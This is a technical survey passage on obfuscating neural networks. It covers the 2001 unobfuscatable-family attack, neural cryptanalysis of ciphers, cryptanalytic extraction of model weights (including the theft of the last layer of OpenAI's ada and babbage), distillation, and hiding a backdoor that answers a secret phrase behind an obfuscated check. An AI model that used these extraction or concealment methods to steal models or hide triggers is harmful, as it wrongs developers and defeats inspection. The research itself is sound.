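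Training became difficult at m = 2^20. A network trained from random weights was only 4 percent accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 steps, although the trend suggests that 512 outputs should have been enough. A network that had already learned the generator with m = 2^18 did much better with the same amount of training.

Neither type of generator could supply the encryption for the 2001 family, because if a network can learn to predict a generator from its outputs, a user can train a similar network to do the same. Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers could make any progress in predicting generators designed to be cryptographically secure.

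### Parities and intermediate steps

A task such as learning parities can become much easier when the examples include intermediate steps. Without such steps, parities have tiny cross-predictability, and training failed in Abbe and Sandon's experiment.

Suppose instead that each training example also lists the running parity after every position. For the input 1011, with the first, second and fourth positions relevant, the list is 1, 1, 1, 0. Each value either equals the previous one or is its XOR with the current input bit, so the network only has to learn which of these two rules applies at each position. If half of the positions are relevant, the cross-predictability of each step is about one half, and the lower bound no longer rules out learning.

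The intermediate steps make the task easier because they disclose the secret. Anyone who reads a few of these lists can see which positions matter. Similarly, if a developer taught a network to encrypt by showing it intermediate results under a fixed key, those results would disclose the key. That is acceptable if the training data stay private and the finished network doesn't reveal them.

### Block ciphers

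A block cipher such as AES repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. In a typical experiment, researchers fix a key, encrypt many random inputs, and train a network on the input-output pairs. They then test whether the network can encrypt new inputs.

*Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) tested this on DES, the predecessor of AES, and found that simple networks succeeded only on versions with fewer than three of the cipher's 16 rounds. Even the one-round result is less impressive than it looks, because one round moves half of the bits without changing them. By copying those bits and guessing the rest, a network can get 75 percent of the output bits right on average without learning any cryptography.

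In *Scalable Neural Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers in Federated Attack Environments*, Jeong, Park and Moon (2026) trained networks on five ciphers, both on a single server and with up to 32 servers sharing the work. The networks were highly accurate on versions with few rounds, but every attempt on AES-128 failed.

In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) explain this by counting how many input bits affect each output bit. After two rounds of AES-128, each output bit depends on 32 input bits, so a complete table for one output bit would have 2^32 rows, or about 4.3 billion. In the full cipher, each output bit depends on all 128 input bits, so the table would have 2^128 rows. They conjecture that for functions that look random, a network does no better than guessing on rows it has not seen. In their experiments, irrelevant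 input bits also made training harder, because the network first had to learn which bits to ignore. When they published, no network had emulated even two rounds of AES-128.

Networks do better when they only have to tell encrypted data from random data. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports successes against 11 rounds of the SPECK cipher and 13 rounds of SIMON, whose full versions have at least 32. Training in stages can help here too. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) found that ordinary training on 10 million examples taught a network nothing useful when the number of rounds was large, but notes that training in stages had worked for eight rounds of SPECK.

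A network of this kind can also help find a key. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) describes attacks on 14 and 15 rounds of SIMON in which a separate program guesses part of the key and uses the guess to undo the last round. The network scores how far from random the result looks, and the program uses these scores to improve its guesses.

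A network can also find a key without such help if the cipher is weak enough. *Using Modular Arithmetic Optimized Neural Networks To Crack Affine Cryptographic Schemes Efficiently* (2025) reports more than 96 percent accuracy on texts of 100 and 500 letters. An affine cipher multiplies each letter's number by one constant and adds another. But with a 26-letter alphabet it has only 312 keys, so a person could try them all.

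The failures on full ciphers are unsurprising, since other methods fail too. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), the best known attack on reduced-round AES reaches seven of the ten rounds and would take about 2^99 steps.

These failures are not evidence that trained networks can't contain the 2001 family. That family needs a cipher that nobody can learn from its outputs, but the developer's network would only have to apply a published rule to a key in its training data.

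Experiments that withhold the key don't test this ability. The work on linear congruential generators comes closer, since those networks learned a rule they could apply to new values of a and c. A comparable experiment on a full cipher would supply the key with each example and teach the cipher's operations separately. The network would still have to learn to combine thousands of these operations with almost no errors.

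### Why the attack has to proceed gate by gate

Even a network with all three abilities could not simply take in its own weights as input, because they are too long. The largest transformer that Tao and Barkeshli describe has 52 million parameters, which take up 832 million bits at 16 bits each. Its context window, the longest input it was designed to process, holds 1,279 numbers of 11 bits each, or about 14,000 bits. The weights are about 59,000 times that length.

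The mismatch is greater for a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 16 trillion bits. A context window of one million tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 holds only 17 million bits.

No Boolean circuit can avoid this problem, but a transformer with a long enough context window could in theory take in its own weights as input. Transformers reuse the same weights at every position, so a longer window need not mean more weights. The transformer would still have to simulate the whole network, including a trillion multiplications, without outputting any of the intermediate results.

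Encrypted gate evaluation avoids this work, because the network handles only one gate at a time.

### How reliable the gates must be

The attack is a long chain of queries, so small error rates add up. If each query fails with probability ε, independently of the others, all s gates are right with probability

(1 − ε)^s ≈ e^(−εs).

The hand-built program with AES has up to about 5 million gates. An obfuscated copy is likely to be larger, and fixing its selector leaves a lookup circuit of nearly the same size. If s = 5 million and the network makes one error in a million queries, the attack has about an e^−5, or 0.7 percent, chance of success. The true chance is slightly higher because some wrong bits don't affect the final answer. For the attack to have a 50 percent chance of success, the network could make only about one error in 7 million queries.

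Networks with hand-set weights can meet this standard. Kim and Lee note that the AES networks built by Gerault and colleagues agree exactly with the cipher whenever the inputs are bits. Ordinary test scores are not precise enough to show whether a trained network meets it. In their largest fixed-modulus experiments, Tao and colleagues tested 32,768 combinations of a and c. One correct prediction for each combination would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1 in 11,000. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about 3 million correct answers in a row.

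The attacker can make up for many errors by varying her queries and taking a majority vote on the encrypted bits, though she has to compute the vote with the same unreliable gate function. Repeating an identical query doesn't help, because the network is deterministic and would give the same wrong answer each time. She also can't tell which answers are wrong, because she can't decrypt them.

To do this, she keeps three ciphertexts for each hidden bit. For every gate in the circuit, she takes two steps:

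1. She applies the gate three times, each time to a different pair of ciphertexts.
2. She computes the majority of the three results three times, with the results in a different order each time. The majority of a, b and c is (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)), which takes four gates.

This takes 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 queries for each original gate. A single error spoils at most one of the three ciphertexts, and the next vote corrects it. The method fails only if at least two of the three results going into a vote are wrong. Each result depends on nine queries: its own gate and the four-gate votes that produced its two inputs. The probability of failure is therefore at most about

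3 × (9ε)² = 243ε².

She can then treat each group of 15 queries as one more reliable gate and apply the same method again, for a total of 225 queries per gate. This helps as long as ε is below 1/243, or about 0.4 percent. For a circuit of 5 million gates, the approximate chances of success are:

| Error rate per query | No voting: 5 million queries | One layer of voting: 75 million queries | Two layers: 1.1 billion queries |
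|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−217 | 0.0005% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10^−22 | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.7% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The ciphertexts she submits to the final test may also contain an error. If the test fails, she can try again with other ciphertexts for the same bits.

So an error rate of one in a million isn't a serious obstacle, provided that the errors are independent. They may well be if they depend on the random-looking strings in the ciphertexts, because each new ciphertext contains a new string. But if the network always gave the wrong answer for 1 XOR 1, all three copies of the gate would be wrong, and so would the result of the vote. If the attacker suspected this, she could build XOR from AND, OR and NOT instead, but that wouldn't work if the network failed on most operations.

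For the largest models, the number of queries is a bigger problem than the error rate. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes roughly 1,000 gates, so a network that uses a trillion weights for each answer corresponds to at least 10^15 gates. With two layers of voting, an error rate of one in a million would still be low enough, but the attack would take more than 10^17 queries and about 2 × 10^29 multiplications. At 10^20 multiplications per second, that would take about 70 years, unless the attacker could first remove most of the gates that have no effect on lookups.

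### Using the attack as a test

The definition of an unobfuscatable family suggests a direct experiment, in which anyone with a network's weights runs the recovery attack on it and checks the result. The experiments on memorisation, code and ciphers described above tested the ingredients separately, and none ran this attack.

The easiest place to start would be a small network that a developer has deliberately trained on the 2001 family. She knows α, β and the keys, so she can first check the parts cheaply:

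1. She submits α to the lookup program and checks that it returns β. She also submits many other strings, including some that differ from α in a single bit, and checks that it returns zeros.
2. She sends millions of gate queries, decrypts the answers with her own key and measures the error rate.
3. She writes a short lookup circuit by hand, evaluates it through the network's gate function and submits the result to the final test.

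The third check is possible because Barak and colleagues prove that their attack works with any circuit that turns α into β, including one written by hand. At k = 128, such a hand-written circuit needs only about 128 gates, with 127 to compare the input with α and one to produce the zeros in β. Even if the network made one error in 10,000 queries, this check would succeed about 99 percent of the time.

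For the full attack, the developer would turn the network itself into a circuit, with the input fixed to request a lookup, and evaluate that circuit gate by gate. If the network had a million weights and used each once per answer, the circuit would have about a billion gates. Without voting, the attack would take about 10^15 multiplications, which a single graphics processor can do within a day. With one layer of voting, it would take 15 times as many.

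To check the result, the attacker in the proof by Barak and colleagues submits the recovered string to the lookup program and sees whether it returns anything other than zeros. If the network behaves as intended, a random string would pass this check with probability 2^−128. The attacker can then use the recovered keys to predict the network's answers to new gate queries.

A successful attack would prove that the network contains a stored secret and a matching, working checker. The attack would also work on every exact copy, however well an obfuscator disguised it. But its success wouldn't prove that the secret is safe from users who can only submit queries. The developer would have to look for leaks separately, and no number of failed searches could prove that there are none.

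A failed attack would prove much less, because the network might make too many correlated errors or contain a different unobfuscatable function, such as the one by Bitansky and Paneth that uses an interactive proof instead of encrypted gates. With a language model not trained for this purpose, the tester would also have to guess which prompts request a lookup or a gate evaluation, and how the model represents an encrypted bit. If she guessed wrong, the attack would fail even if the functionality were there.

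## Can trained networks be copied from their answers alone?

An attacker with black-box access can copy some trained networks almost exactly. The largest network copied from start to finish in the experiments below has about 100,000 parameters, and none of these attacks works on a whole production language model.

If queries are enough to rebuild a network, its developer can obfuscate it perfectly by publishing the rebuilt version. Barak and colleagues made this point about exactly learnable classes. But such an obfuscator would be useless, because anyone who could query the original could already have made the copy. If Mistral's Large 4 were such a network, customers could have reconstructed it during the preview. The copy would hide only details that never affect an answer, such as the weights of a unit that is always off.

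### How exact extraction works

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate when the input moves in a straight line. When a unit switches, the slope changes, and the size of the change depends on that unit's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built their attack on this property. Suppose the hidden network is

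f(x₁, x₂) = 5 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 4) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1).

The attacker knows that it has two hidden units, but sees only the value of f.

1. **Finding a critical point.** She keeps x₂ at 0 and raises x₁ from −10. The output stays flat until x₁ = −1, then rises with slope 2, and from x₁ = 2 with slope 12. Each bend is a critical point, an input at which some unit's sum is exactly zero. A binary search finds it quickly.
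2. **Measuring the change in slope.** At the point (2, 0), the slope along x₁ changes from 2 to 12, a difference of 10. Along x₂ it changes from −13 to 2, a difference of 15. The other unit adds the same amount on both sides, so it cancels out. The weights of the unit that switches are therefore in the ratio 2 to 3, ignoring signs.
3. **Comparing the signs.** She moves along both inputs at once. If the two weights had the same sign, the slope would change by 10 + 15 = 25. It changes by only 5, so the signs are opposite. The weights are 2 and −3, or −2 and 3, and the constant is −4 or 4, because the sum has to be zero at (2, 0).
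4. **Finding the overall sign.** At (−1, 0), the same method shows that the other unit has two equal weights, so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount doesn't affect it. She compares f(2, 0) = 6 with f(3, −1) = 31 and f(1, 1) = 6. The first unit is off in the direction of (1, 1), so its weights are 2 and −3.
5. **Peeling off the layer.** Once she has both units, she can compute their values for any input. What remains is a weighted sum, and a few more queries give her the output weights 5 and 2.

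She cannot tell whether the first unit has weights 2 and −3 with an output weight of 5, or 4 and −6 with an output weight of 2.5. Both versions compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which she picks.

In a network with more layers, the attacker treats the outputs of the layers she has recovered as the inputs of the next one. She can't set these values freely, because on average half of the units are off at any given input, and she can't measure a unit's outgoing weights while it is off. She therefore combines partial results from several critical points of the same unit. To find which critical points belong to the current layer, she compares the weights they give. Two critical points of one unit in that layer give the same weights up to scale, while points from deeper layers usually give unrelated results.

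Rounding errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10^−6 in the first layer became 10^−4 in the second, which could prevent them from recovering the third. They added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits before the attack moves to the next layer.

### Attacks on the raw output

The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the network's raw output computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Under these conditions, they extracted a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries. Finding each unit's overall sign was the slow part because, in general, their method had to try combinations of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with every unit in a layer.

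Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with methods that run in polynomial time. They applied them to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that the experiments assumed the unsigned weights were already known. In practice, nobody could recover those weights beyond the third hidden layer.

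Liu and colleagues then ran the complete attack on trained networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. On a digit classifier, they recovered 99.68 percent of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy had all the weights it needed for only about 75 percent of inputs. Most of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is easy to recover, while a single missing weight in a later layer can affect the output for a large share of inputs. One such weight in this network affected the output for 11 percent of inputs.

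More queries would not have helped with that weight. To measure the connection between two units, the attacker needs a critical point of the later unit at which the earlier one is on. If the earlier unit is off at all of the later unit's critical points, those points contain no information about the connection, even though both units may be on together elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable with current methods. With layers of 16 units, their attack stopped at the seventh layer.

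*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attacker doesn't have to know the architecture either. She guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and runs part of the attack each time. One test of each guess uses the comparison in step 4 above. The output stays the same on exactly one side of the critical point if the guess is right, but changes on both sides if the guess is too low, because she can't hold constant the units she has missed.

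| Attack | Network | Queries | Time | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | One hidden layer of 128 units, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | Under an hour | Error below 4 × 10^−8 on every input |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Eight hidden layers of 8 units, about 6,800 parameters | 300 million | 1 hour 47 minutes | Relative error below 3 × 10^−5 on 75 percent of inputs |
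| Shen and colleagues (2026) | Two hidden layers of 64 units, about 55,000 parameters | 8.4 million | 44 minutes | Error below 1.4 × 10^−8 on every input |

Even the best of these copies is approximate, while an obfuscator must preserve every output exactly. But for a classifier that reports only a label, an error of 10^−8 changes the answer only when the two highest scores are almost equal.

### Attacks that see only labels

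Many services return only a label, such as "dog", without the scores. The attacker then can't measure slopes, but she can trace the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change to the input changes the answer. The boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a unit switches. She can work out a unit's weights from enough of the bends it causes.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind that aims at a fully equivalent copy. The paper reports that the attack takes several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of units. Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) described a method that, by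 their analysis, runs in polynomial time.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes the claim that the method takes polynomial time. The method needs inputs at which each unit switches on or off, and some units hardly ever switch. In 20-layer networks trained on small images, Ito and colleagues found units that stayed on, or stayed off, for practically every random input. The chance of catching the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. An attacker can safely leave out a unit that is always off, but a unit that is always on feeds into every later layer, so leaving it out spoils the rest of the attack. Ito and colleagues recover these always-on units indirectly, from the bends that units in the next layer cause.

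The signs are also hard to recover. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the sign method of 2024 left errors in the deep layers of a network with four hidden layers of 64 units. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes how an attacker can guess the doubtful signs and test each guess by trying to recover the next layer, but ten doubtful signs would require up to 1,024 attempts.

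In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recover the signs from data the attacker has already collected. They describe their attack as the first to extract trained deep networks from labels alone, with no inside access at any step. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies matched the originals' labels on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs.

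This measure of success would miss the kind of secret that matters for obfuscation. In the 2001 family, the lookup program returns something other than zeros on only one input in 2^128. A hand-built network might implement this with a unit that switches on only when the input is α. An extraction attack couldn't distinguish that unit from one that is always off, so it would discard the unit and still score nearly 100 percent. The attacks succeed on small image classifiers partly because little of what these networks do is confined to so few inputs.

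### Production language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars in fees.

The last layer turns a list of h internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores, but each list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of the layer's weight matrix. A user who collects the scores for more than h prompts will find that only h of the lists are independent. This gives her h, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. She can then calculate the matrix, up to an unknown transformation of the h internal values. The method can't recover the earlier layers. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the method harder to use.

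The slope-based attacks on small networks don't transfer easily to the remaining layers. Users of a language model submit tokens, so they can't move an input by a millionth to look for a bend. Most current language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bends. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes an attack on a type of block that many of these models contain. But it assumes that the attacker can choose the numbers that go into the block, whereas in a hosted model these numbers come from earlier layers.

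Low precision makes even image networks harder to copy. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and don't apply to its own larger convolutional networks, which compute with 16 bits. Neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart in a common 16-bit format, compared with about 2 × 10^−16 with 64 bits. If an attacker estimates a slope from two 16-bit outputs just above 1, at inputs 0.01 apart, rounding alone can shift the result by 0.1.

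Better methods may remove some of these obstacles, but the largest network copied from its answers alone so far is about ten million times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters.

### Small networks that resist every query attack

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no extraction attack can work for all ReLU networks, even shallow ones. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* for learners that may choose their own queries and only have to predict the network's answers on random inputs. The result holds for networks of depth 6 if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, and for networks of some constant depth if learning with errors is hard.

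The proof puts a pseudorandom function f_K inside a network that accepts any real numbers. The network turns each number into a bit according to its sign and applies f_K to the bits. Because a ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, the conversion fails for numbers very close to zero, and the network returns 0 whenever any number is in that band. If each input consists of 128 numbers drawn from the standard bell curve, and the band runs from −0.001 to 0.001, the network returns this uninformative 0 for about 10 percent of inputs and a value of f_K for the rest.

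An efficient learner that could predict this network's answers could be used to tell f_K from a random function, just as a network that learned a cipher from its outputs could. The only new step is answering the learner's queries, which can contain any real numbers. For each query, the tester returns 0 if any input is in the band. Otherwise, it converts the signs of the inputs to bits and returns the unknown function's value on those bits.

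Learning from random examples is harder still. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) gives a hardness result for networks of depth 3 on normally distributed inputs, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes networks with a single hidden layer that are hard to learn. However, Shen and colleagues credit Daniely and Granot with a method that uses queries to recover an equivalent copy of any network with one hidden layer, even when its architecture is unknown.

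Goldreich's pseudorandom generator, on which the hard networks with one hidden layer depend, shows why chosen queries can reveal more than random examples. The secret is a string of bits. Each example lists a few positions in the string, and a fixed rule computes the label from the bits there. Suppose the rule takes five bits and XORs the first three with the AND of the last two. Random examples rarely overlap in a useful way. But a user who can choose the positions can submit two lists that differ only in the first entry, and the labels agree exactly when the bits at the two differing positions are equal. About one such comparison per bit narrows the secret to two candidates, and further queries can determine which is correct.

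These theorems concern networks whose weights a designer has chosen around a secret key, so they don't show that a network trained on photographs is hard to copy. But they imply that once a network has a few layers, its architecture alone doesn't guarantee that it can be copied. Any argument that trained networks can be copied therefore has to rely on something about training.

### Distillation as an approximate obfuscator

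A developer who accepts an approximate copy can train one on the original network's answers, so that the copy reveals no more than queries to the original would. This is called distillation, with the original as the teacher and the copy as the student. It works for networks of any architecture and size, including those far too large to extract exactly.

The guarantee holds only if she draws the inputs from a source that users can also access. If she knows that the teacher gives a special answer on a secret string and includes that string in the training data, the student may learn something that no user could have found. Without that string, the student will almost certainly lack the special behaviour.

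Distillation requires an additional training run, and the student is usually worse than the teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. On the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. The students had already been trained on other data, so they scored higher than they would have if distillation had started from random weights.

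Two networks with similar scores can give different answers. If R1 solves 79.8 percent of a set of problems and the larger student solves 72.6 percent, they could both be right or both be wrong on anywhere from 52.4 to 92.8 percent of them. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a network that performs the task well from those who want one that reproduces the original's answers, including its mistakes. Only the second kind of copy counts as an approximate obfuscation.

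Even close agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a copy has the original network's parameters. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and combines weight recovery with training on predicted labels. In the paper's largest artificial network, this method recovered between 51 and 57 units of the deepest hidden layer when the units were leaky, meaning that they pass on a fraction of negative sums, but none when they were ordinary ReLU units. The first stage used privileged access to the original's internal values, so a user with only queries would do worse.

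Rare behaviour is the most likely to disappear. Suppose a model behaves unusually on one request in a million, and the developer collects 100,000 answers for distillation. There is about a 10 percent chance that any of them shows the unusual behaviour, and a single example may be too little for the copy to learn from. Losing the behaviour is an advantage if it is a backdoor, but if it is the correct response to a rare medical emergency, the copy is worse in a way that an average score won't show.

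Distillation fails for some functions. Nobody can learn pseudorandom functions, or the functions in Bitansky and Paneth's theorem on approximate copies, from their answers, even approximately. Whether distillation works for trained networks in general depends on how simple their learned functions are.

### Simplicity bias, and simplicity by which measure

Training seems to favour simple functions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Part of this bias exists before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) gave small networks random weights and recorded each network's answers to all 128 possible seven-bit inputs. Lists of answers that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten came up far more often than irregular ones.

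If trained networks computed only simple functions, queries might be enough to copy them all. Queries are enough for functions of low degree. A function of n bits has degree at most 3 if it is a weighted sum of terms that each multiply at most three of the bits. A user can find the weights by submitting every input with at most three ones and subtracting the weights she already knows from each answer. For f = 4 + 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, the input 00 gives the constant, 4. The input 10 gives 6, so x₁ has weight 6 − 4 = 2. The input 01 gives 4, so x₂ has weight 4 − 4 = 0. The input 11 gives 3, so x₁x₂ has weight 3 − 4 − 2 = −3. For 100 bits and degree 3, this method takes 166,751 queries.

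Simplicity can also mean a short description, and the two measures often disagree:

| Function of 100 or more bits | Degree | Length of description | Queries needed to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-3 sum with random weights of 1 or −1 (100 bits) | 3 | About 167,000 bits | 166,751 |
| Parity of 50 hidden positions (100 bits) | 50 | About 100 bits | 100 |
| Pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key (128 bits) | High | 128 bits and a short public program | Infeasible |

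A pseudorandom function can't have low degree, because the method above would then reveal it. It also can't noticeably resemble a low-degree function. If its answers matched the parity of some three positions in a 128-bit input 51 percent of the time, an observer could try all 341,376 sets of three positions and find one that predicts the function better than chance.

A member of the 2001 family combines both extremes. Its lookup program agrees with the constant function zero on all but one input, so a learner biased towards low degree will learn zero and miss the secret. Its gate function contains a pseudorandom function and has no useful low-degree approximation. But the whole program has a very short description, because every member of the family is the same short program apart from 640 secret bits. A bias towards short programs would therefore not exclude it.

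The experiments by Valle-Pérez and colleagues support a narrower bias than that, toward functions with visible regularities. They measured complexity with a compression algorithm, which looks for repetitions in a list of answers. A pseudorandom function's answers contain none that an efficient algorithm could find, so such an algorithm would rate the function as highly complex, even though a few pages of code and a key describe it completely. Parities also suggest that the bias is narrower, because they have very short descriptions and gradient training from a random start still fails to learn them.

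This makes ordinary training unlikely to find the gate function by itself, but it doesn't show that users can learn trained networks from queries. After training on many sequences with partial patterns, Tao and Barkeshli's transformers learned number generators whose outputs look irregular but follow a short program. With suitable data, networks can learn functions that don't look simple at first, and the data may also supply a key that no query reveals.

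## Could trained networks be hard to copy and still possible to obfuscate?

Some programs are hard to copy from their answers, yet an obfuscator can protect them. If trained networks were like this, a developer could publish a working model and keep secrets inside it that no customer could have found with queries. The best-understood examples are far simpler than a trained network and return the same answer on almost every input.

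### Password checks

Cryptographers call a password check a point function. It returns 1 on one secret string x and 0 on every other input, so if x is long and random, users can't copy the function exactly by querying it.

In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai credited Canetti and Wee with obfuscators for point functions. Canetti's obfuscator treats the password x as a whole number. It picks a random element r of a suitable group, such as a set of remainders modulo a large prime, and publishes r and r^x. To check a guess y, the program computes r^y and compares it with r^x.

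With the prime 23, r = 3 and the password 7, the obfuscator publishes 3 and 2, because 3^7 = 2,187 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The program rejects the guess 5, because 3^5 = 243 leaves a remainder of 13. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the password x from r and the remainder of r^x.

The security proof assumes a strong version of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, r^x looks like a random group element even if x comes from an uneven distribution, provided that no single value of x is likely. A simulator that doesn't know x can then give the attacker r and a random group element in place of r^x. This works for all but a few passwords. An attacker's program might contain a list of common passwords and react when one of them fits, but the simulator can contain the same list and try each password with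 a query.

The length of that list depends on how small the gap between attacker and simulator has to be. Goldwasser and Kalai call an obfuscator weak if the simulator may depend on the permitted gap. All the constructions they knew of in 2005 were weak in this sense.

### Evasive functions and compute-and-compare programs

Point functions are a type of evasive function. In a Cryptography Stack Exchange answer, the cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau defines a class of functions as evasive if, for any fixed input, a function drawn at random from the class returns 0 with overwhelming probability.

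For example, suppose a program contains two random numbers a and b and accepts a pair (u, v) exactly when v = au + b modulo a prime q. For each u, the program accepts exactly one v, so any pair a user picks in advance has a 1/q chance of being accepted. If q is about 2^128, the user will almost certainly see only rejections.

Couteau describes a VBB obfuscator, from later work by Barak and other co-authors, for programs that test whether a secret low-degree polynomial is zero modulo a large prime. The program above is one of these, because it tests whether au + b − v = 0. The obfuscator publishes the coefficients in an encoded form. Anyone can add and multiply the encoded numbers a limited number of times and test whether the result is zero, but should learn nothing else. The proof assumes that such encodings exist, and Couteau warns that this assumption has weaknesses comparable to those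 of the iO schemes that use similar encodings. The work by Barak and his co-authors also reached mainly negative results on evasive functions in general, so a program can't necessarily be obfuscated just because it returns 0 almost everywhere.

Compute-and-compare programs allow more complicated behaviour. Such a program contains a function f, a target y and a message z. On input x, it returns z if f(x) = y and zeros otherwise. The function f can be any efficient computation. For example, it might extract the last 128 bits of a long document, so that the program returns z whenever the document ends with a secret phrase.

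Cryptographers can obfuscate these programs if learning with errors is hard and someone who knows f still can't predict y. One approach is to publish f in encrypted form. The user applies it to x with fully homomorphic encryption and gets an encrypted f(x). A small obfuscated program then decrypts this value, compares it with y and releases z if they match. This program consists of matrices with random errors added, and multiplying the right matrices gives a recognisable result only if the comparison succeeds.

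Both programs in the basic construction of Barak and colleagues have this form. The lookup program C releases β if its input matches α. The checker D runs a submitted program P on α and checks whether the result is β. An obfuscator can therefore protect either program by itself, but the 2001 proof shows that no obfuscator can protect both when an attacker has them together.

### A learnable network with a few secret exceptions

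A trained network as a whole is not evasive. An image classifier is useful because it gives different answers to different photographs, and each answer tells a user something about it. But part of a network may be evasive, such as a backdoor that reacts to one secret phrase, or a memorised document that the network continues only after a long exact quotation. This suggests a simple model of a trained network:

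F(x) = zᵢ if x is the secret input aᵢ, and g(x) otherwise.

Here g is a function that users can learn exactly with queries. Suppose there are 1,000 secret inputs of 128 random bits each. A user who submits 2^40 queries finds one of them with a probability of about 2^−78, or 3 × 10^−24, so she can't copy F exactly. A developer can still obfuscate it:

1. She learns g with queries, as a user would, and writes a new program for it.
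2. For each exception, she makes an obfuscated compute-and-compare program that returns zᵢ on the input aᵢ.
3. She publishes a program that tries all 1,000 checks and returns g(x) if none of them succeeds.

She shouldn't reuse the original weights for g, because they might contain traces of the exceptions. A simulator can learn g the same way and add 1,000 dummy checks that never succeed. If the exceptions are random and unrelated to the rest of the program, no efficient attacker can distinguish the two versions.

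The method also works for a backdoor that switches to a completely different behaviour. The developer could encrypt a second model under a key z and have the obfuscated check release z when it receives the secret phrase. An attacker without the phrase would have the second model only in encrypted form.

This sketch depends on conditions that large trained networks may not meet. No known attack learns g exactly for a network of practical size, and an approximate copy of g would give only an approximate obfuscation. The developer also needs a complete list of exceptions. She knows the ones she planted, but training may have created others, and she can't search 2^128 inputs for them. The published program would lack any exception she missed, so it would not compute the same function as the network.

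Even with an exact g and a complete list of exceptions, the method fails if the exceptions are related to g. Alagic and colleagues' variant of the 2001 family has the form above, with one secret exception that maps α to β. On all other inputs it returns fixed strings that include an encryption of α and a matching test for β, and anyone with the code can use these to recover the secret. So if learning with errors is hard, no obfuscator can hide the secret in some networks that are learnable except on a single input.

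Ordinary training data are unlikely to contain such matching parts, so the model gives some reason to think that memorised secrets alone don't prevent obfuscation. It provides little evidence about the rest of the network, where the method needs a g that users can learn exactly.

### What the attacker already knows

In practice, attackers usually know something before they receive an obfuscated program. Goldwasser and Kalai give the example of Alice, who wants her assistant Bob to decrypt her messages about travel. She gives him an obfuscated program that contains her secret key but decrypts only messages that begin with "subject:travel". A month later, she gives him a similar program for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, and the second should remain secure even though Bob has the first. A developer who publishes successive versions of a model is in Alice's position.

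Cryptographers call such knowledge auxiliary input. Under the stronger definition of security, both the attacker and the simulator receive it, and a single simulator must work for every possible auxiliary input. Auxiliary input is called dependent if it may be related to the particular program, as in Alice's case, and independent if it is fixed before anyone draws the program from its family.

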